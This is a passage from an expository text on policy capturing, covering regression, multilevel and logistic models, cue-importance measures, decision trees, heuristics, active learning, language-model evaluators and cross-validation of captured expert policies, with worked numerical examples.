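The number of cues that count as "used" also depends on the significance threshold. In one study, 26 psychiatrists deciding whether to prescribe haloperidol appeared to use an average of 2.4 symptoms at a threshold of 0.05, 1.9 at 0.01 and 1.0 at 0.001. Beckstead found that, for four of the seven livestock experts in the pig study, the typical cue was more strongly related to the ratings of photographs than to the ratings of written descriptions, although far fewer cues reached significance with the photographs. Effects estimated from so few ratings tend to be too large, so this does not prove that the experts used more from the photographs.

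### One judge at a time

Analysts first fit a separate regression for each judge. Pooling the judges' ratings would provide more cases, but the resulting weights might not describe any judge's policy. Suppose one doctor gives pain a weight of 10 and age none, and another does the reverse. If both rate the same patients, a single regression on all their ratings gives each cue a weight of 5, a policy neither doctor follows. In *Disentangling Contributions of Process Elements to the Fair Process Effect*, administrative assistants rated the fairness of a supervisor in 48 invented situations. They fell into three groups with different policies, which a pooled regression would have hidden.

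Pooling also exaggerates the amount of evidence. In a teaching example from Arrègle and Ulaga's *Les modèles linéaires hiérarchiques* (2003), 48 managers in Poland and Romania each rated 30 possible alliance partners described by nine cues. Ordinary regression treats the resulting 1,440 ratings as independent, even though ratings by the same manager resemble one another more than ratings by different managers.

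Arrègle and Ulaga recommend a *multilevel model*, which estimates separate weights for each judge while drawing on data from all of them. At the first level, each manager has an equation like the one above. At the second, each manager's weight for a cue equals the group's average weight plus a personal deviation. The analyst can then examine what the deviations depend on. *A Policy-Capturing Study of the Simultaneous Effects of Fit* (2002) used such a model to study how people's fit with their job, group and organisation affected their satisfaction at work. The study found that work experience explained some of the differences in weights.

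The model also improves imprecise individual estimates by moving them towards the group average. Suppose one doctor's ratings give pain a weight of 12 with a standard error of 4, while the average across doctors is 6 with a standard deviation of 3. The doctor's estimate then counts for 3²/(3² + 4²) = 0.36, and the combined weight is 6 + 0.36 × (12 − 6) = 8.2. If more cases reduced the standard error to 1, the doctor's estimate would count for 0.9 and the combined weight would be 11.4.

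Borrowing from colleagues' judgements helps if the doctor's high weight on pain was an accident of a small sample. But if the doctor really does care about pain more than they do, it mixes their policy into a system meant to reproduce the doctor's. For a model of one expert, collecting more of that expert's judgements is better than borrowing from others.

Many multilevel models don't let the weights vary between people. *Relative importance and interactions of factors influencing low-value care provision* gave each Swedish physician a separate constant, so some could be more inclined than others to provide low-value care, but gave them all the same weights because the model was already complex. This is reasonable for studying the average physician, but it cannot show how an individual physician weighs the cues.

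### Yes-or-no decisions

A weighted sum suits a rating from 0 to 100 better than a decision to admit a patient or send her home, since it can produce "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. For such decisions analysts use *logistic regression*, which applies the weighted sum to the logarithm of the odds:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁X₁ + … + bₖXₖ

Here p is the probability that the expert will decide yes, not the probability that yes is correct. For example, a doctor's decisions to admit might follow −1 + 2A + 0.6B + 0.4C, with the same three cues. For a patient with only abnormal blood pressure, the sum is −1 + 2 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0, which means even odds, or p = 0.50. Severe pain adds 1.2 to the sum, which multiplies the odds by 3.3 and raises the probability to 0.77. For a patient with none of the three signs, severe pain also multiplies the odds by 3.3 but raises the probability only from 0.02 to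 0.06. An analyst reporting how much severe pain changes this doctor's probability of admitting a patient therefore has to specify the patient's other signs.

Logistic regression can fail to produce a usable weight when an expert's decisions are very consistent. If a doctor admits every patient with abnormal blood pressure and nobody else, the fit keeps improving as the weight for blood pressure grows, so the ordinary fitting method never reaches a final value.

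*Do nurses reason 'adaptively' in time limited situations* used logistic models to predict nurses' judgements from heart rate, temperature, blood pressure and consciousness, and compared the judgements made with and without time pressure. The researchers pooled the nurses and widened the margins of error because each nurse made several judgements. This keeps the repeated judgements from exaggerating the evidence, but the weights still describe the nurses as a group.

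### Measuring importance

Readers of a captured policy usually want to know how important each cue is. For the doctor who rated urgency, the answer depends on the measure:

| Cue | Raw weight | Share of summed weights | Standardised weight | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 20 | 67% | 0.94 | 88% |
| Pain | 6 | 20% | 0.28 | 8% |
| Age | 4 | 13% | 0.19 | 4% |

Blood pressure has 20 of the 30 points in the summed weights, or 67 per cent. This figure compares how far each cue moves a rating. Variance is in squared units, so comparing how much of the spread in the ratings each cue produces means squaring the weights, which gives 400, 36 and 16. Blood pressure then has 400 of 452, or 88 per cent. Squaring makes the largest cue look more dominant and the small ones close to negligible, although severe pain still moves this doctor's rating by 12 points.

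Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012) conclude in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression* that "importance" has no meaning until the analyst names a measure. The common measures of importance measure different things, and each fails under different conditions.

**Raw weights** are the b's. An analyst can use them directly to make predictions, but not to rank cues measured in different units, because a weight's size depends on the unit. For example, the weight for age is twelve times larger when age is in years rather than months.

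**Standardised weights**, or beta weights, remove the units by multiplying each raw weight by the standard deviation of the cue and dividing by that of the judgements. In the example, the standard deviations are 1 and 21.3, so the standardised weight for blood pressure is 20/21.3 = 0.94. The drawback is that these weights depend on the patients as well as the doctor. If only 2 per cent of patients had abnormal blood pressure, the variance of that cue would fall from 1 to 0.08. Even if the doctor's policy stayed the same, blood pressure would then account for 38 per cent of the explained variance and pain for 43 per cent. Pain would appear to be the most important cue, although abnormal blood pressure would still raise a rating by 40 points.

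*Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) tested how much the measures depend on the case set. Fourteen people judged cases under three patterns of correlation between the cues. The standardised weights and the simple correlations changed significantly from one pattern to another, but the raw weights did not, so the researchers concluded that raw weights are the best index. With 14 judges, the study could have missed modest changes in the raw weights, but the result is what we would expect if people keep the same policy when the mix of cases changes.

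**Hoffman's relative weights** divide the explained variance among the cues. For each cue, the analyst multiplies the standardised weight β by the cue's simple correlation r with the judgements, and divides by R²:

w = β × r / R²

These shares always add up to 1. When the cues are uncorrelated, β equals r and the formula gives the 88, 8 and 4 per cent in the table. Hoffman designed the formula for correlated cues, where β alone can mislead. In his example, the first cue correlates 0.4 with the judgements, the second is uncorrelated with them, and the two cues correlate 0.707 with each other. The regression gives standardised weights of 0.8 and −0.566, even if the judge never saw the second cue. Hoffman's formula gives relative weights of 1 and 0.

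But the second cue may deserve a weight above zero. Suppose a fast heartbeat can come from illness or anxiety, so a doctor lowers her illness ratings for anxious patients. Anxiety also raises heart rate, which raises her ratings, and the two effects could cancel out, leaving anxiety uncorrelated with the ratings. Its relative weight would then be 0, although she took it into account for every patient. Hoffman's weights can also be negative, as Nathans and colleagues point out, and a negative share of variance has no sensible interpretation.

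**Dominance analysis** calculates the average increase in R² when a cue is added to every possible combination of the other cues. It takes 1,023 regressions for ten cues and 32,767 for fifteen. **Relative-weight analysis**, a later method unrelated to Hoffman's formula despite its name, gets similar answers with less computing. It replaces the cues with uncorrelated stand-ins that resemble them as closely as possible, measures how strongly each stand-in predicts the judgements, and divides that predictive strength among the original cues. The cues' shares are never negative and add up to R², as Chan (2026) explains in *Evaluating the Tonidandel & LeBreton Relative Weights Analysis Method*.

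These two methods are popular for correlated predictors, but they can give weight to a cue the expert ignores. Suppose a doctor rates severity from pain alone, and pain and stiffness correlate at 0.8 across patients. Pain alone gives an R² of 1, and stiffness alone gives 0.64. Adding pain to stiffness raises R² by 0.36, while adding stiffness to pain doesn't raise it at all. Averaging each cue's two contributions gives 0.68 for pain and 0.32 for stiffness, and relative-weight analysis gives the same split. Stiffness gets about a third of the weight because its correlation with pain makes it a fair predictor of the ratings. Hoffman's formula correctly gives it zero here.

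A simulation study, *A Monte Carlo comparison of relative importance methodologies* (2004), found that importance measures ranked predictors most differently when the predictors were numerous and highly correlated. Records of real cases often have both features. An analyst who reports a single ranking from such records should at least check whether another measure reverses it.

### Cues that go together

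No index can recover information that the cases do not contain. In the set of cases below, pain and stiffness correlate at 0.93, and the last two columns show the predictions of two different policies.

| Pain | Stiffness | Doctor's rating | 7 × pain + 3 × stiffness | 3 × pain + 7 × stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 13 | 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 27 | 23 |
| 4 | 5 | 43 | 43 | 47 |
| 6 | 5 | 61 | 57 | 53 |
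| 7 | 8 | 74 | 73 | 77 |
| 9 | 8 | 84 | 87 | 83 |

The first policy gives pain more than twice the weight of stiffness and the second does the opposite, yet each accounts for 97.4 per cent of the variance in the ratings. The least-squares solution gives both cues a weight of 5 and accounts for 98.0 per cent, but the standard error of its pain weight is about 2, so it is hardly better supported than the other two. Even a model that leaves out stiffness and gives pain a weight of 10 accounts for 94 per cent.

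The two policies agree on this set of patients because no patient's pain and stiffness scores differ by more than a point. For a new patient with 9 for pain and 1 for stiffness, the first policy predicts a rating of 66 and the second predicts 34. A system would have no sound basis for using either model to question the doctor's rating of that patient, however well the model fitted the earlier cases.

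Different sets of weights can fit almost equally well even when correlations are less extreme. Waller's *Fungible weights in multiple regression* shows that with three or more predictors, infinitely many sets of weights give any chosen level of fit below the best. UCLA's *How can I generate fungible regression weights* illustrates this with the test scores of 200 pupils, predicting writing from reading, mathematics and science. The best weights give an R² of 0.467. Among sets that give 0.462, the standardised weight for reading ranges from 0.15 to 0.35 and the weight for science from 0.11 to 0.30, so either subject can have a much larger weight than the other.

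More cases reduce the standard errors, and with enough of them an analyst could show that an R² of 0.467 is statistically higher than one of 0.462. That would show which weights are closer to the expert's own only if the equation were exactly right. If the expert also uses an unrecorded cue or responds to a cue nonlinearly, the best-fitting weights may not be the closest, and a difference of 0.005 in R² is a poor reason to choose one set over another.

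The most direct remedy is to ask the expert about cases where the two cues differ, such as a few patients with severe pain and little stiffness. If such patients never occur, the analyst can combine the cues into one score, or report their joint effect without dividing it between them. The joint effect is secure in the table above, because a patient one point higher on both cues gets a rating ten points higher under all the models.

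### What the weights show about the expert

In the triage example, the doctor saw only three cues, and they varied independently. The analyst can therefore say that changing blood pressure from normal to abnormal on the page raised her rating by 40 points on average, with pain and age held constant. A weight of the same size estimated from past records would support a weaker claim, because it could include the effect of a cue missing from those records.

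A claim about how much weight a judge gives a cue should also name the question the judge answered, because leaving it out can mislead. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, 28 general practitioners in Ireland judged how severe patients' chronic back pain was and how likely it was to disable them in future. They gave more weight to mobility and current pain when judging severity, and more to the patient's motivation when judging future disability. The weighted sums also fitted the severity judgements better, with an average R² of 0.78 against 0.71 for future disability.

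The analyst can use the weights to make a definite prediction of the doctor's next rating, and can check such predictions against cases kept out of the fitting. The percentages do not measure shares of her thinking. Blood pressure accounts for 88 per cent of the explained variance, but that does not mean she spent most of her time on it, looked at it first or would name it as her main reason.

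## Choosing between weighted sums and rules

Weighted sums usually predict experts' judgements well, as the studies collected by Karelaia and Hogarth show, even though experts often describe their own thinking as rules and patterns. A clinician may believe that a high score on one test means something different when another is low, and an air-defence operator may treat a single sign as decisive whatever the other signs are. A weighted sum allows for neither, because it gives each cue the same effect in every case and is *compensatory*, meaning that a strong cue can make up for a weak one. The analyst therefore has to decide whether a more complicated model is worth fitting.

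### Why so many policies look like sums

Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan gave the standard explanation in 1974. *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making* (Ganzach, 1998) restates their argument that a weighted sum does well when the cues are *conditionally monotone*, meaning that each cue always points in the same direction, whatever the values of the others. For example, more pain never makes a patient look less ill. Under that condition, a nonlinear model can usually explain only a little more of the variance, even if the true policy is nonlinear.

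Suppose a doctor rates severity by multiplying pain by stiffness, each scored from 1 to 3. The best weighted sum is 2 × pain + 2 × stiffness − 4, and its predictions are in brackets:

| | Stiffness 1 | Stiffness 2 | Stiffness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain 1 | 1 (0) | 2 (2) | 3 (4) |
| Pain 2 | 2 (2) | 4 (4) | 6 (6) |
| Pain 3 | 3 (4) | 6 (6) | 9 (8) |

The weighted sum is always within one point of this doctor's judgements and accounts for 92 per cent of their variance, although the doctor does not make them by adding.

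Noise makes the difference even harder to see. If 30 per cent of the variance in the doctor's ratings were due to chance, the multiplication rule would account for only 70 per cent, and the sum for about 65. Errors in the cues also blur sharp rules. A doctor might admit every patient whose pain is above 7, but if a nurse recorded the pain score an hour earlier, some patients recorded at 6 will have reached 8 by the time the doctor sees them. In the records, the admission rate will then rise gradually with pain score instead of jumping at 7.

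Weighted sums fit well partly because of how researchers prepare the cues. Dawes notes that they code or recode each cue so that it relates to the outcome in only one direction. For example, potassium in the blood is dangerous when it is either too low or too high, so a doctor might rate urgency at 80, 20 and 80 for low, normal and high levels. A straight line through those ratings is flat, which gives potassium a weight of zero. If the analyst replaces the level with its distance from normal, the line fits perfectly.

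Recoding one cue at a time cannot help when its direction depends on another cue. In an asthma attack, fast breathing normally drives carbon dioxide in the blood down. A normal level in someone breathing fast is therefore alarming, because it suggests that the patient is tiring. A doctor might rate four patients like this:

| Breathing | Carbon dioxide | Doctor's rating | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
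| Normal | Normal | 10 | 25 |
| Normal | Low | 40 | 25 |
| Fast | Low | 40 | 55 |
| Fast | Normal | 70 | 55 |

The weighted sum accounts for half the variance and gives carbon dioxide a weight of zero, although carbon dioxide changes the doctor's rating by 30 points at either breathing rate.

### Adding an interaction

The smallest fix is to add an *interaction term*, a regression column that holds the product of two cues. If fast breathing (B) and normal carbon dioxide (C) are coded +1 and their opposites −1, the model 40 + 15B + 15BC reproduces all four ratings. But ten cues form 45 pairs, so a model with every cue and every pair has 55 weights to estimate. At five cases per weight, the expert would have to judge 275 cases. It is better to add only the interactions that experts mention or that earlier research suggests.

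Lewis Goldberg tested 65 of the nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly used to tell psychosis from neurosis with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that scores patients on a set of scales. Only one rule was significantly related to the part of the actual diagnoses that a weighted sum did not predict, which is no more than chance would produce.

Ganzach looked for rules in the clinicians' judgements instead. He reanalysed data in which 29 clinicians had rated 861 patients from least to most psychotic. Their ratings depended partly on *scatter*, the spread of a patient's scores within the psychotic scales and within the neurotic ones. This was reasonable because one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, and an average hides a single high score. Adding the two scatter terms to the best five-scale sum raised its correlation with the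 diagnoses from 0.44 to 0.46 in one set of patients not used for fitting, and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another.

So the clinicians were using a real pattern, but it added only two or three percentage points of explained variance. Defenders of regression can reasonably take this as support. Ganzach answers that even a small gain can be valuable when people use a model to make decisions about a large population, and that the pattern may help explain how the cues and the diagnosis are related.

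### Rules that stop early

In a *noncompensatory* policy, some cues cannot make up for others. Fast-and-frugal heuristics are noncompensatory policies in which the judge checks the cues in a fixed order and stops at the first one that is enough to make the decision. One of them, the matching heuristic, applies to decisions with a default, such as granting bail.

To fit the model, the analyst finds each cue's critical value, which is the value associated with the punitive decision, and ranks the cues by the share of cases with that value that ended punitively. For a new case, the model checks the first k cues in order and predicts a punitive decision as soon as it finds a critical value. If it finds none, it predicts leniency. The analyst tries every k and keeps the one that best reproduces the decisions used for fitting.

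Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, tested a heuristic of this kind on bail decisions in two London courts. In both, it predicted the decisions better than a more complex model based on the principles of due process. The cues that helped predict the decisions were earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench, and Dhami concluded that the judges were "passing the buck". Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases, which makes buck-passing more plausible but doesn't prove it, because the bench and the prosecution might both have reacted to something Dhami did not record.

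Arndt Bröder objected that the comparison was unfair because the heuristic could choose how many cues to use, while the weighted model had to use them all. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, examined this objection and found a more serious problem in how the model's weights were set. Each cue's weight was the share of punitive decisions at its critical value. If 75 per cent of defendants with the critical value get a punitive decision and 70 per cent of the others do, the cue gets a weight of 0.75. A cue for which those shares are 50 and 30 per cent gets only 0.50, although it makes four times as much difference. A regression would not weight cues this way, so Dhami's result shows that the heuristic beat one particular weighted sum but leaves open how it would do against regression.

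Leiser and Schatzberg coded 639 closed files from two traffic judges in an Israeli town. They combined fines, licence suspensions and prison terms into one index and split it at the median into harsh and lenient sentences. In each of 50 runs, they fitted the models to a random half of the files and predicted the other half. Dhami's version of the heuristic did significantly worse than a sum that weighted each cue by the difference it made. After they had also improved the heuristic, it did about as well as the sum, although it used fewer than two cues on average and the sum used at least six.

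This near-tie is weaker evidence for simple rules than it sounds, because the better versions of the heuristic were correct only about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Neither kind of model captured much of how the judges decided, possibly because the files omitted information the judges used or because the judges weighed fines and prison differently from the index.

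One of the judges combined cues in a way that a weighted sum would misrepresent. He gave harsh sentences to 89 per cent of Arab defendants who failed to appear in court, compared with 46 per cent of Arab defendants who appeared, 49 per cent of Jewish defendants who failed to appear and 45 per cent of Jewish defendants who appeared. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers found it after trying several sets of cues, and fewer than 30 defendants were both Arab and absent. But anyone reviewing that judge's sentencing would want to know about the pattern, even if it adds little to the overall fit. The other judge showed no such pattern.

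### Trees and evolved rule sets

A *decision tree* is a more flexible set of rules, in which the answer to one question determines which question comes next. The C4.5 algorithm builds one from past decisions by finding the question that most reduces uncertainty about the decision. Suppose an operator has called eight of sixteen radar contacts hostile. That is one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. If the operator called seven of the eight fast contacts hostile and one of the eight slow ones, knowing the speed reduces the uncertainty to 0.54 bits, a gain of 0.46. If altitude splits the contacts into two groups of eight, with five called hostile in one and three in the other, the gain is only 0.05. The algorithm therefore splits on speed, repeats the search within each group, and then prunes branches that are based on too few cases. It also adjusts the gain to avoid favouring cues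 with many values merely because they divide the cases into small groups.

Daniel Lafond and his colleagues in Canada used C4.5 decision trees to model how people classified contacts in a simulated naval air-defence task. *Linear Versus Non-Linear Policy Capturing in a Dynamic Classification Task* compared each person's tree with a logistic regression. The trees fitted better and, in cross-validation, were better at predicting decisions left out of the fitting. The complexity of a person's tree was significantly correlated with that person's response times, which suggests that the trees may have reflected something about how people were deciding. Vallières, Lafond and colleagues (2015), in *Capturing Non-linear Judgment Policies Using Decision Tree Models of Classification Behavior*, reported the same advantage over linear regression, and the group extended the work in a 2017 journal article.

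These results make a good case for trees in this task, but the task favours them. The designers of a simulation decide how the cues determine the right answer. If they use thresholds and combinations of cues, people who learn the task will follow rules that a tree can easily copy. Defenders of regression could add that a plain weighted sum is the weakest form of their method, since an analyst can recode cues and add interactions.

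A tree's better predictions are poor evidence that the person was following noncompensatory rules. *A Machine Learning Approach to Predict Human Judgments* (2019) compared machine-learning models with logistic regression on two kinds of task, one that called for compensatory judgement and one that did not. The machine-learning models predicted people's judgements better in both. Flexible models can therefore predict better even where weighing and adding is the appropriate strategy. They may be picking up a nonlinear response to one cue, or a habit peculiar to the task.

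Rothrock and Kirlik (2003), in *Inferring Rule-Based Strategies in Dynamic Judgment Tasks*, used a genetic algorithm to search for whole sets of rules. The algorithm starts with random candidates, scores them, and makes new ones by mixing parts of the best and changing a few details at random, over many generations. Each candidate was a set of rules such as "if the aircraft is fast and has a military radar, call it hostile". Rothrock and Kirlik scored each set on whether it covered all the operator's judgements, how concrete its rules were, and whether any rule was unnecessary. Concreteness matters because a single vague rule could cover every judgement without predicting any of them. However, requiring a set to cover every judgement can produce rules for the operator's slips.

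They tried the method on the highest and lowest scorers in a simulated combat information centre, the room in a warship where the crew identify aircraft and ships. In an ordinary lens-model analysis of the high scorer, one weighted sum predicted the operator's judgements and another predicted the truth, and the errors of the two sums correlated perfectly. Random inconsistency could not produce that, so this operator evidently knew something about the task that a weighted sum could not express. The inferred rules helped to interpret what that was. This is some of the best evidence that regression can miss real skill, but the comparison covers only two people. A 2012 chapter, *Inferring Fast and Frugal Heuristics from Human Judgment Data*, still describes the technique as "not yet fully mature".

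### What flexibility costs

A regression uses every case to estimate every weight, whereas a tree divides the cases as it grows. If a tree splits 64 judgements with three yes-or-no questions in a row, each final group has eight cases on average, and a rare combination of answers may have one or none. A tree that keeps splitting can fit all 64 judgements, including those the expert would change on a second look. This is *overfitting*, and it makes a model's accuracy on the cases used to build it a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones.

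The explanation can also change when the predictions hardly change. Suppose that speed alone matches 16 of an operator's 20 decisions and altitude alone matches 15. If the operator had decided differently about one contact that speed got right and altitude got wrong, speed would match 15 and altitude 16. A tree that starts with the better match would then have altitude at the top instead of speed, which would change what a reader concludes the operator considers first. Averaging many trees makes the predictions steadier but leaves no single tree to read. An analyst also cannot count on simplifying a complicated model afterwards. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* argues that in some cases converting a predictive model into an interpretable one of similar accuracy is computationally intractable.

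Rule-based models need many cases when an algorithm has to search through thousands of possible trees, not simply because they use rules. *Learning From Small Samples* examined three simple families of rules on 63 natural data sets: using a single cue, checking cues in order, and counting cues with equal weight. A few training cases were enough for substantial progress in learning them. A matching heuristic with two cues may therefore need fewer cases than a regression with ten.

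With 50 or 100 judgements from one expert, a sensible starting point is a weighted sum with carefully coded cues, plus any interaction the expert can name. A tree is also worth trying if the expert describes thresholds or signs that decide the judgement on their own. It should replace the sum only if it predicts new judgements clearly better, because its explanation is less stable.

### Choosing the next case

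Analysts can reduce the number of cases the expert has to judge by using a model to select them, a method called *active learning*. The expert judges a few cases, and the analyst fits a provisional model and applies it to a pool of unjudged ones. The program selects the case whose answer would be most useful, the expert judges it, and the analyst refits the model. Lewis and Catlett's *Heterogeneous Uncertainty Sampling for Supervised Learning* describes *uncertainty sampling*, in which the most useful cases are those the model classifies with the least certainty.

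Suppose an operator calls any contact above a certain speed hostile, and the analyst has 100 contacts sorted by speed. Asking about the middle one rules out half the possible thresholds, and each further question can halve the remainder, so seven questions are enough to locate the threshold. Asking about seven contacts chosen at random would typically leave about a fifth of the range in doubt.

The saving depends on the operator being consistent, because one wrong answer early on directs all the later questions to the wrong cases. People also waver most on cases near a threshold, so repeating some of them is worthwhile. A program that presents only cases its model is uncertain about can miss a rule that the model doesn't include. For example, the operator may also call any contact hostile if it ignores a radio warning, however slow it is. If the model already predicts slow contacts with high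 confidence, the program may never present one.

Chatelais, Lafond and colleagues (2020) applied active learning to policy capturing in *Improving Policy-Capturing with Active Learning for Real-Time Decision Support*. Members of the same group, Grossetête, Marois and colleagues (2022), then compared ways of choosing cases on three data sets in *Active Learning for Capturing Human Decision Policies in a Data Frugal Context*. They distinguish exploitation, which refines what the model already suggests, from exploration, which tries parts of the range where the expert has judged few cases. Each had strengths and weaknesses, and they found benefits in a hybrid of the two. Whichever method analysts use, they should still draw some cases at random so that they have ordinary ones to check the model on.

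### When the evidence is text

All these models need a table of cues, but much expert evidence comes as letters, reports and transcripts. Leiser and Schatzberg coded 639 court files by hand, but few research teams could read 18,937. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) used machine learning on that many French appeal-court rulings about where children should live, to test whether individual judges' patterns affect the outcome.

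An analyst can have a language model read each document and fill in the table, then fit a regression or a tree as before. The analyst can still inspect the weights, but any misreading becomes an error in the cues, so someone should check a sample by hand. The instructions should allow "not stated" as an answer, or the language model may supply a likely value where the document gives none. The analyst should remove the expert's conclusion from the text before extraction. Otherwise the extracted cues may reflect that conclusion, which would make the captured policy look far more predictable than it is.

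Alternatively, the language model can imitate the expert directly, working from past judgements or written instructions. This keeps details that nobody thought to put in a table, but it leaves no weights to read, and any reasons the language model writes may not be the expert's. An analyst can change one fact in a document and see whether the model's answer changes, but this only shows what influences the model. To learn whether that fact also influences the expert, the analyst would need the expert to judge the altered document too.

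Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, 2026) built automated evaluators this second way for Forum AI, to grade how AI systems answer news questions. They interviewed senior experts about actual AI answers, asking what they had noticed and what would have changed their minds. A small team turned the interviews into written standards. Other experts used the standards to label examples, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The developers then adjusted the evaluators to match those labels as closely as they could.

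The evaluator had to assign each source cited in an answer to one of six types, such as scholarly or journalistic, and say whether a state controlled the outlet. On about 150 sources not used in development, two experts agreed at 0.83 for type and 0.69 for state control, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The evaluator's F1 scores against the settled labels were 0.81 for type and 0.97 for state control. F1 has a maximum of 1 and falls when a system misses labels the experts gave or adds ones they did not. Counting all six types equally lowered the score for type to 0.75, so the evaluator did worse on some of the less common types.

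The experts judged neutrality by rules. They settled on a flowchart that classifies the user's request and then applies standards for that kind of request. An answer that argues one side is acceptable if the user asked for an argument, but not if the user asked an open question. One-sidedness therefore has no fixed weight, much like carbon dioxide in the asthma example. Two experts using the flowchart reached an agreement of 0.72, and the evaluator's F1 was 0.86 on 159 held-out answers.

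Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to devise their own ways of grading sources without the experts' standards or labels:

| Comparison with the experts | Expert-guided evaluator | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Spotting bad sources (agreement beyond chance) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
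| Ranking of whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error for whole answers, out of 100 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

They conclude that encoding the experts' reasoning is the critical step. The comparison does not isolate that step, because the agents also lacked the labels and the definition of a bad source, and had only one round of revision. A fairer comparison would have given the agents the same labelled examples without the standards drawn from the interviews. Even the expert-guided evaluator's rankings of whole answers only loosely matched the experts' rankings, which matters to anyone who wants to compare AI systems by overall score.

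The method also differs from policy capturing in what it is meant to reproduce. Goldfarb and colleagues deliberately kept any one expert's personal views out of the standards, and the formula that turns the source labels into an overall score came from the panel, not from a regression on its members' judgements. They acknowledge that a different panel might have produced different labels. A system meant to detect when a particular doctor departs from her usual practice would need that doctor's own judgements, including those her colleagues would have overruled.

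## Testing how well the model predicts later judgements

Because of overfitting, an analyst should test a captured policy on judgements that played no part in the fitting before anyone relies on it. Four tests are common, each harder to pass than the one before:

| Test | What is new to the model | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the same cases | Nothing | The weights may reflect accidents in those ratings |
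| Cross-validation | The cases | The expert may judge differently on another day |
| New cases at a later date | The cases and the occasion | The expert may judge differently at work than in a study |
| Live work | The cases, the occasion and the setting | The policy or the mix of cases may change later |

Hammond used half of the patients to predict his clinicians' estimates for the other half. This was a cross-validation because all the patients belonged to the same study.

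Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early regression research in 1971, and Brehmer and Brehmer reviewed thirty years of policy capturing in 1988. Lehner and Sadigh (1991), in *Reasoning under Uncertainty*, summarise this tradition as finding that a regression model of an expert usually predicts the expert's future judgements well, even in clinical work that seems to depend on recognising patterns. That summary is fair, but how well the model predicts can vary widely with the test, the mix of cases and the expert's consistency.

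### Held-out cases and shrinkage

The simplest way to get new cases is to hold some back. In ten-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the cases into ten groups, fits the model to nine, uses it to predict the judgements in the tenth, and repeats this for each group. Leave-one-out cross-validation holds back one case at a time, which helps when there are few cases.

Accuracy nearly always falls between the fitted cases and the held-out ones. This drop is called *shrinkage*, and for a regression the analyst can work out roughly how large it will be. Suppose an expert's ratings follow a weighted sum of k cues plus random variation with variance σ². The regression estimates k + 1 coefficients from n cases, and in doing so it bends slightly towards the accidents in those ratings. Its average squared error is then about

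- σ² × (1 − (k + 1)/n) on the fitted cases, and
- σ² × (1 + (k + 1)/n) on new ratings of similar cases, where the same accidents do not recur.

Suppose an expert's policy accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in her ratings and chance accounts for the other 36. With ten cues and 50 cases, (k + 1)/n is 0.22. The model will appear to account for about 72 per cent of the variance (1 − 0.36 × 0.78) but will account for only about 56 per cent in new ratings (1 − 0.36 × 1.22). With 200 cases, the figures are 66 and 62 per cent.

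In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes gives an example of how much this can matter. He used graduate students' test scores, grades and the selectivity of their colleges to predict how faculty would later rate them. An equally weighted sum of the three had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. Weights fitted to half the students gave a lower correlation when applied to the other half. Dawes was predicting an outcome rather than a judge's decisions, but shrinkage works the same way for both, so an analyst with few cases should check whether the fitted weights predict better than equal ones.

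Cross-validation can also fail without any sign if the held-out cases are not new. An analyst who showed some cases twice to measure reliability has to keep both copies in the same group, or the model will be tested on cases that were also used to fit it. The same applies to several decisions about one patient. And if the analyst chose the cues after looking at all the judgements, the held-out ones have already influenced the model.

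### What a useful model has to beat

An accuracy of 90 per cent means little unless we know how often the expert gives the most common answer. In *Pilots' decision-making during unstabilized approaches*, Salvan, Marois and colleagues (2022) asked four experienced airline-type pilots to judge landing approaches in which the aircraft had strayed from its proper speed or path. The pilots could either land or "go around" (abort the landing and try again). Each pilot judged 50 written and graphical cases. The researchers pooled these 200 decisions to build one model with the Cognitive Shadow, Thales's system for running a captured model alongside an expert. All four pilots then judged the same 30 new cases, and the researchers tested the model against the majority's answers.

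The group model matched the majority in 29 of the 30 cases, or 96.67 per cent. But the majority chose to land in 27 of them, so always predicting "land" would have scored 90 per cent. The evidence that the model had learned when pilots go around comes only from the other three cases, and it got two of them right. In one of the 27 landing cases, the pilots split two against two, and the researchers used the model's own prediction to break the tie, so that case was certain to count as a match. If they had broken the tie the other way, the model would have matched 28 of the 30 cases.

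The model also looks less impressive as a predictor of one pilot's judgements. According to the published counts, it agreed with the third pilot in 26 of the 30 cases, while always predicting "land" would have agreed in 24.

A more demanding test is whether a doctor's own model predicts her decisions better than a colleague's model does. Doctors who trained together may judge so alike that a model of either one predicts both. Suppose a doctor's own model correctly predicts 88 of her next 100 decisions and her colleague's model predicts 82. If the two models give the same prediction in 88 cases, the difference comes from the other 12, where her own model was right nine times and her colleague's three times. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The result would therefore be weak evidence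 that her model had captured anything particular to her judgement.

A model of the whole group can predict a doctor's later judgements better than a model of that doctor alone, because it has more cases to learn from. The group model is useful to a hospital that wants to know what its doctors would usually do. It is less useful for a system meant to detect when one doctor departs from her own practice, because the system will also flag every habit that sets her apart from her colleagues.

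### The limit set by the judge's own noise

As the example of Hoffman's two judges showed, an expert's own inconsistency limits how well any model can predict the expert. To derive the limit, write each judgement as

J = T + E

where T is what the expert's policy gives for the case and E is random variation, unrelated to T and different each time. Two judgements of the same case share only T, so the correlation between them, the repeat reliability, is

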